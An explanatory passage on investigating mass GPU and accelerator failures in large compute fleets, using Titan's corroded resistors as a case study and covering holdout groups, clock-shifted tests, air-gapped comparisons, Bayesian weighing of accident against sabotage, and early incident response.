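Failure rates varied with the GPU's height in its cabinet, as *SSH-Net* found, and with the column of cabinets it was in. The column pattern was hard to see on a floor plan but became clearer when Min and colleagues arranged the columns in the order in which the network connected them. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* attributes the differences to how far the cooling air had to travel and how the scheduler assigned jobs. Wang and colleagues point out that a resistor could fail whenever current flowed through it, even if the GPU was idle, so workload probably mattered mainly because busy GPUs are hotter. An operator who sees failures in a strange pattern across a building should check the network and job records before suspecting that somebody chose the targets.

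Age and date are hard to separate in such data. Most of Titan's original GPUs entered service at about the same time and reached three and a half years old in 2016, so a trigger that spread gradually through the machine that year could have produced a similar peak. In a simplified calculation, Zimmer and colleagues assume that 9,500 newer replacement GPUs lost one server a day and 9,188 older ones lost five. That makes the older GPUs about five times as likely to fail in the same room on the same date, so the date alone couldn't explain the failures. But the newer GPUs also had better resistors, and it took examination under a microscope to show whether age or the resistors mattered.

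Nvidia also built a model that ranked the GPUs by their risk of failure, based on age, location and heat. It was more than 90 per cent accurate at the peak. Nvidia had stopped making the module and had to restart production. The laboratory replaced the 9,500 riskiest modules first and eventually more than 11,000, and by April 2018 failures had fallen to about two a day. An operator can therefore sometimes limit the damage well before it fully understands the failures, and the model would have been nearly as useful if someone had weakened the resistors deliberately.

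### Tests that separate the explanations

Titan's investigators had to work mostly from records of past events, but an operator who prepares in advance can run experiments. The most useful preparation is to keep a few holdout groups of accelerators on different firmware, clocks or networks for comparison. Each group should contain a random mix of ages, batches and sites and do the same work as the rest of the fleet. Otherwise, a difference in failures might only reflect a difference in the chips.

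Operators can tell whether an update is to blame by keeping a group of accelerators on older firmware. The US National Center for Supercomputing Applications found a storage problem in a similar way, according to Ahlgren and colleagues. Users complained that their sessions were hanging. The centre had been timing small file operations every minute, and response times had worsened at the exact minute when engineers changed the storage servers' firmware. Going back to the old version solved the problem immediately. This is strong evidence that the firmware change caused the problem, but it isn't evidence of anyone's motives. If accelerators fail on both firmware versions, the payload or bug might be in both versions or in the silicon.

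A holdout group avoids most of the drift that spoils comparisons over time, because a heatwave or a change in workload affects both groups. But it takes many failures to show a difference, so the method is useful for explaining a large rise in failures and poor at discovering a small one. With 10,000 of the 100,000 accelerators held out, if a firmware payload doubled failures in the rest, the difference would reach three standard deviations in about two weeks. If the payload raised failures by 10 per cent, that would take almost two years, or about 33 weeks with half the fleet held out.

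The second group runs with its clocks shifted. A few isolated servers set 30 days ahead, like those suggested earlier for testing updates, would give the rest of the fleet a month's warning of a date trigger. Servers set 30 days behind should keep working after the others stop. The operator has to keep a separate record of the true time. Security certificates and software licences also have expiry dates, so some failures will be unrelated to the chips.

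A shifted clock will not affect a circuit that counts cycles since the last power cut, like the counters described earlier. To test for one, the operator can cut power to different servers on different days. If each server later fails after the same number of days of continuous running, the cause is almost certainly a counter. A counter that survives power cuts, like the one in HPE's drives, would instead make chips fail at the same total hours of service.

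The third group has no outside network connection, and staff bring in its data and software on inspected drives. If it keeps running when the connected fleet stops, the trigger probably depended on an outside signal or service. The cause could still be an accident, such as a licence server outage. If the isolated group stops as well, the trigger may be a timer or something in the files that staff brought in. An operator who has saved those files can run them again on a spare machine. If they reliably cause the failure, the operator can halve the set of suspect files with each further test. Ten tests are enough to find one bad file among a thousand, unless the trigger needs two files together.

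Swapping chips between sites can show whether a fault lies in the chip or the building. Engineers at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre routinely move suspect GPUs to isolate a problem, and track them by serial number. If a slow chip stays slow at another site, the fault is in the chip. If it recovers, and a healthy chip slows down in its old place, the cause is more likely the power, cooling or air.

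Swaps can mislead when the damage is permanent. A Titan module corroded partly by the air at Oak Ridge would have kept failing wherever it was moved. To find such a cause, the operator would have to send healthy chips to the suspect site and wait, perhaps for years. Zimmer and colleagues considered moving Titan's older GPUs but decided against it, partly because hotter positions would have made them fail faster.

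Laboratory analysis is slow and expensive, so it makes sense to send parts only after other tests have narrowed the search. The laboratory should get both failed and healthy chips, matched by age and batch, without being told which are which. If it gets five of each and finds a feature in all the failed chips and none of the healthy ones, the chance of that split arising by luck is 1 in 252. The laboratory should start with electrical measurements and X-rays, and cut the chips open last. Failure to find a cause would not point to sabotage. Oles, Schmedding and colleagues, in *Understanding GPU Memory Corruption at Extreme Scale*, still count GPU memory corruption among the least understood problems in supercomputer reliability.

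### Updating from a low prior

Suppose that 300 accelerators from one delivery stop working in the same week, two years after installation. The operator takes ten healthy accelerators of the same model from a delivery only a few months old and isolates them. When the operator sets their clocks to two years after their installation, all ten stop working.

Bayes' rule shows how much this result should change the operator's mind. For each explanation, the operator multiplies the probability before the test by the chance of seeing this result if the explanation were true, then scales the answers so that they add up to 100 per cent. Every number in this example is invented:

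| Explanation | Probability before the test | Chance that all ten stop | Probability after the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear | 20% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Bad batch | 40% | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| Environment | 20% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Accidental timer | 19.9% | 90% | 99.5% |
| Malicious timer | 0.1% | 90% | 0.5% |

The test practically rules out wear, since the ten chips had hardly aged. It raises the probability of sabotage fivefold, but only because it eliminates three other explanations. An accidental timer is still 199 times as likely as a malicious one, as it was before the test, because both respond to the clock in the same way. Repeating the test would not change this ratio. A typical accidental cause would be a certificate that expires after two years.

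If all ten chips had kept running, the probability of a malicious timer would have fallen from 0.1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent. This assumes that nine in ten such timers respond to the server's clock, which would be too optimistic for a counter in silicon.

If the failures happened during a trade dispute with the vendor's home country, and such timing is five times as likely under sabotage as under an accident, the probability of sabotage rises from 0.5 to about 2.5 per cent. The timing is much weaker evidence than it seems because there is usually some dispute under way.

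Then an investigator finds that the timer's code checks the customer's identity and runs only on this operator's machines. If that is 2,000 times as likely in a malicious timer as in an accidental one, the probability of sabotage rises to 98 per cent. But an operator who started at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 would reach only about 33 per cent after the same evidence. The figure of 2,000 also needs checking, because vendors sometimes write special code for one customer's servers for legitimate reasons.

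### Evidence of intent

Code or circuitry that selects a target is some of the strongest evidence of intent an operator could find. A mistake can easily stop every chip after 60 days but is unlikely to stop only the chips in one country. The locks Dragon Sector reported in Newag's trains are suspicious for this reason, since one depended on the location of a competitor's workshop.

Concealment is also hard to explain as an accident, for example when code behaves well because it detects a test, reports a false cause for the failure, or deletes itself afterwards. But apparent concealment can be innocent. Vendors scramble some code to protect trade secrets, and a chip may report the wrong error because nobody tested that error message.

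The source-code and layout comparisons described earlier could reveal a mismatch between the approved design and the product, which would show that something entered outside the normal process. But a faulty tool or a mix-up between versions can also cause a mismatch, so it matters what the difference does.

The best evidence of intent is probably the vendor's records of who wrote the change, what reason they gave, who approved it and who signed the release. An operator normally can't demand these records, though a court or a government might be able to. Even with the records, investigators could blame the wrong person, because an intruder could have used an employee's account.

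Several things that tend to raise suspicion are weak evidence of sabotage. An undocumented function may exist for factory tests, as Microsemi said of the one in its chip. A vendor that refuses to answer questions may be worried about lawsuits. A government's motive is also weak evidence, because some government would benefit from almost any failure in a large AI fleet.

Physical analysis doesn't always establish intent either. On Titan, somebody chose or accepted resistors that could not withstand sulphur. An ordinary purchasing or design mistake explains this far better than sabotage does, since the parts took years to fail, failed unpredictably, and Nvidia had to restart a production line. But a saboteur could in theory have made the same choice.

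### While the cause is unknown

The operator has to act long before the investigation ends. If chips are failing quickly, the first few hours might go as follows:

1. Disconnect the healthy parts of the fleet from outside networks and from the affected part, and stop all automatic updates and job restarts.
2. Leave about ten failed machines switched on and untouched, since cutting the power would erase the contents of their registers and memory.
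3. Restart some of the other machines, on different firmware versions if possible, and note which ones recover and for how long.
4. Copy the firmware from several failed and healthy chips, along with the drivers, logs, server disks and the data that the jobs were using.
5. Label each failed chip with its serial number, position and time of failure, and record everyone who handles it.

The firmware copies should come from the chips themselves, because a fresh download from the vendor might differ from what was running. It also helps to record which server did which part of the work. Meta once traced silent data corruption to 32 neighbouring values, out of two trillion in a model, that had suddenly become enormous. Salpekar and colleagues explain that engineers found the faulty server by looking up which machine had held those values.

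Isolating a fleet of 100,000 accelerators and stopping its work wastes about $4.8 million a day at $2 per GPU-hour, so an operator would not want to do it for a 10 per cent rise. For a slow rise, it makes more sense to keep the fleet running, preserve the failed parts and set up the holdout groups.

The vendor may quickly offer a firmware update that fixes the problem. If the cause is an ordinary bug, delaying the update only prolongs the outage, but an attacker who controls the firmware could use the update to remove both the payload and the evidence. The operator can save the old firmware first, install the new version on a few machines, and leave some failed machines without the update.

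The same conflict arises over failed parts, which a vendor often wants back before it sends free replacements. The vendor should get some of them, because it has the design data. In Titan's case, Nvidia used that advantage and found the bad resistors. But if the operator returns every failed chip, nobody else can examine them. It would be sensible for the purchase contract to let the operator keep a sample, and for the operator to send part of it to a second laboratory that the vendor doesn't control. Keeping ten chips would cost at most about $300,000, even if the vendor refused to replace them.

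Since Titan, Oak Ridge's contracts have required sulphur-resistant parts in suppliers' bills of materials and made subcontractors liable for the full life of the system. Oak Ridge also monitors its air for corrosive gases. Operators of the same chip should also compare failure records early. If a second company with different buildings and workloads sees the same failures in the same week, both can stop suspecting their own cooling without waiting for laboratory results.
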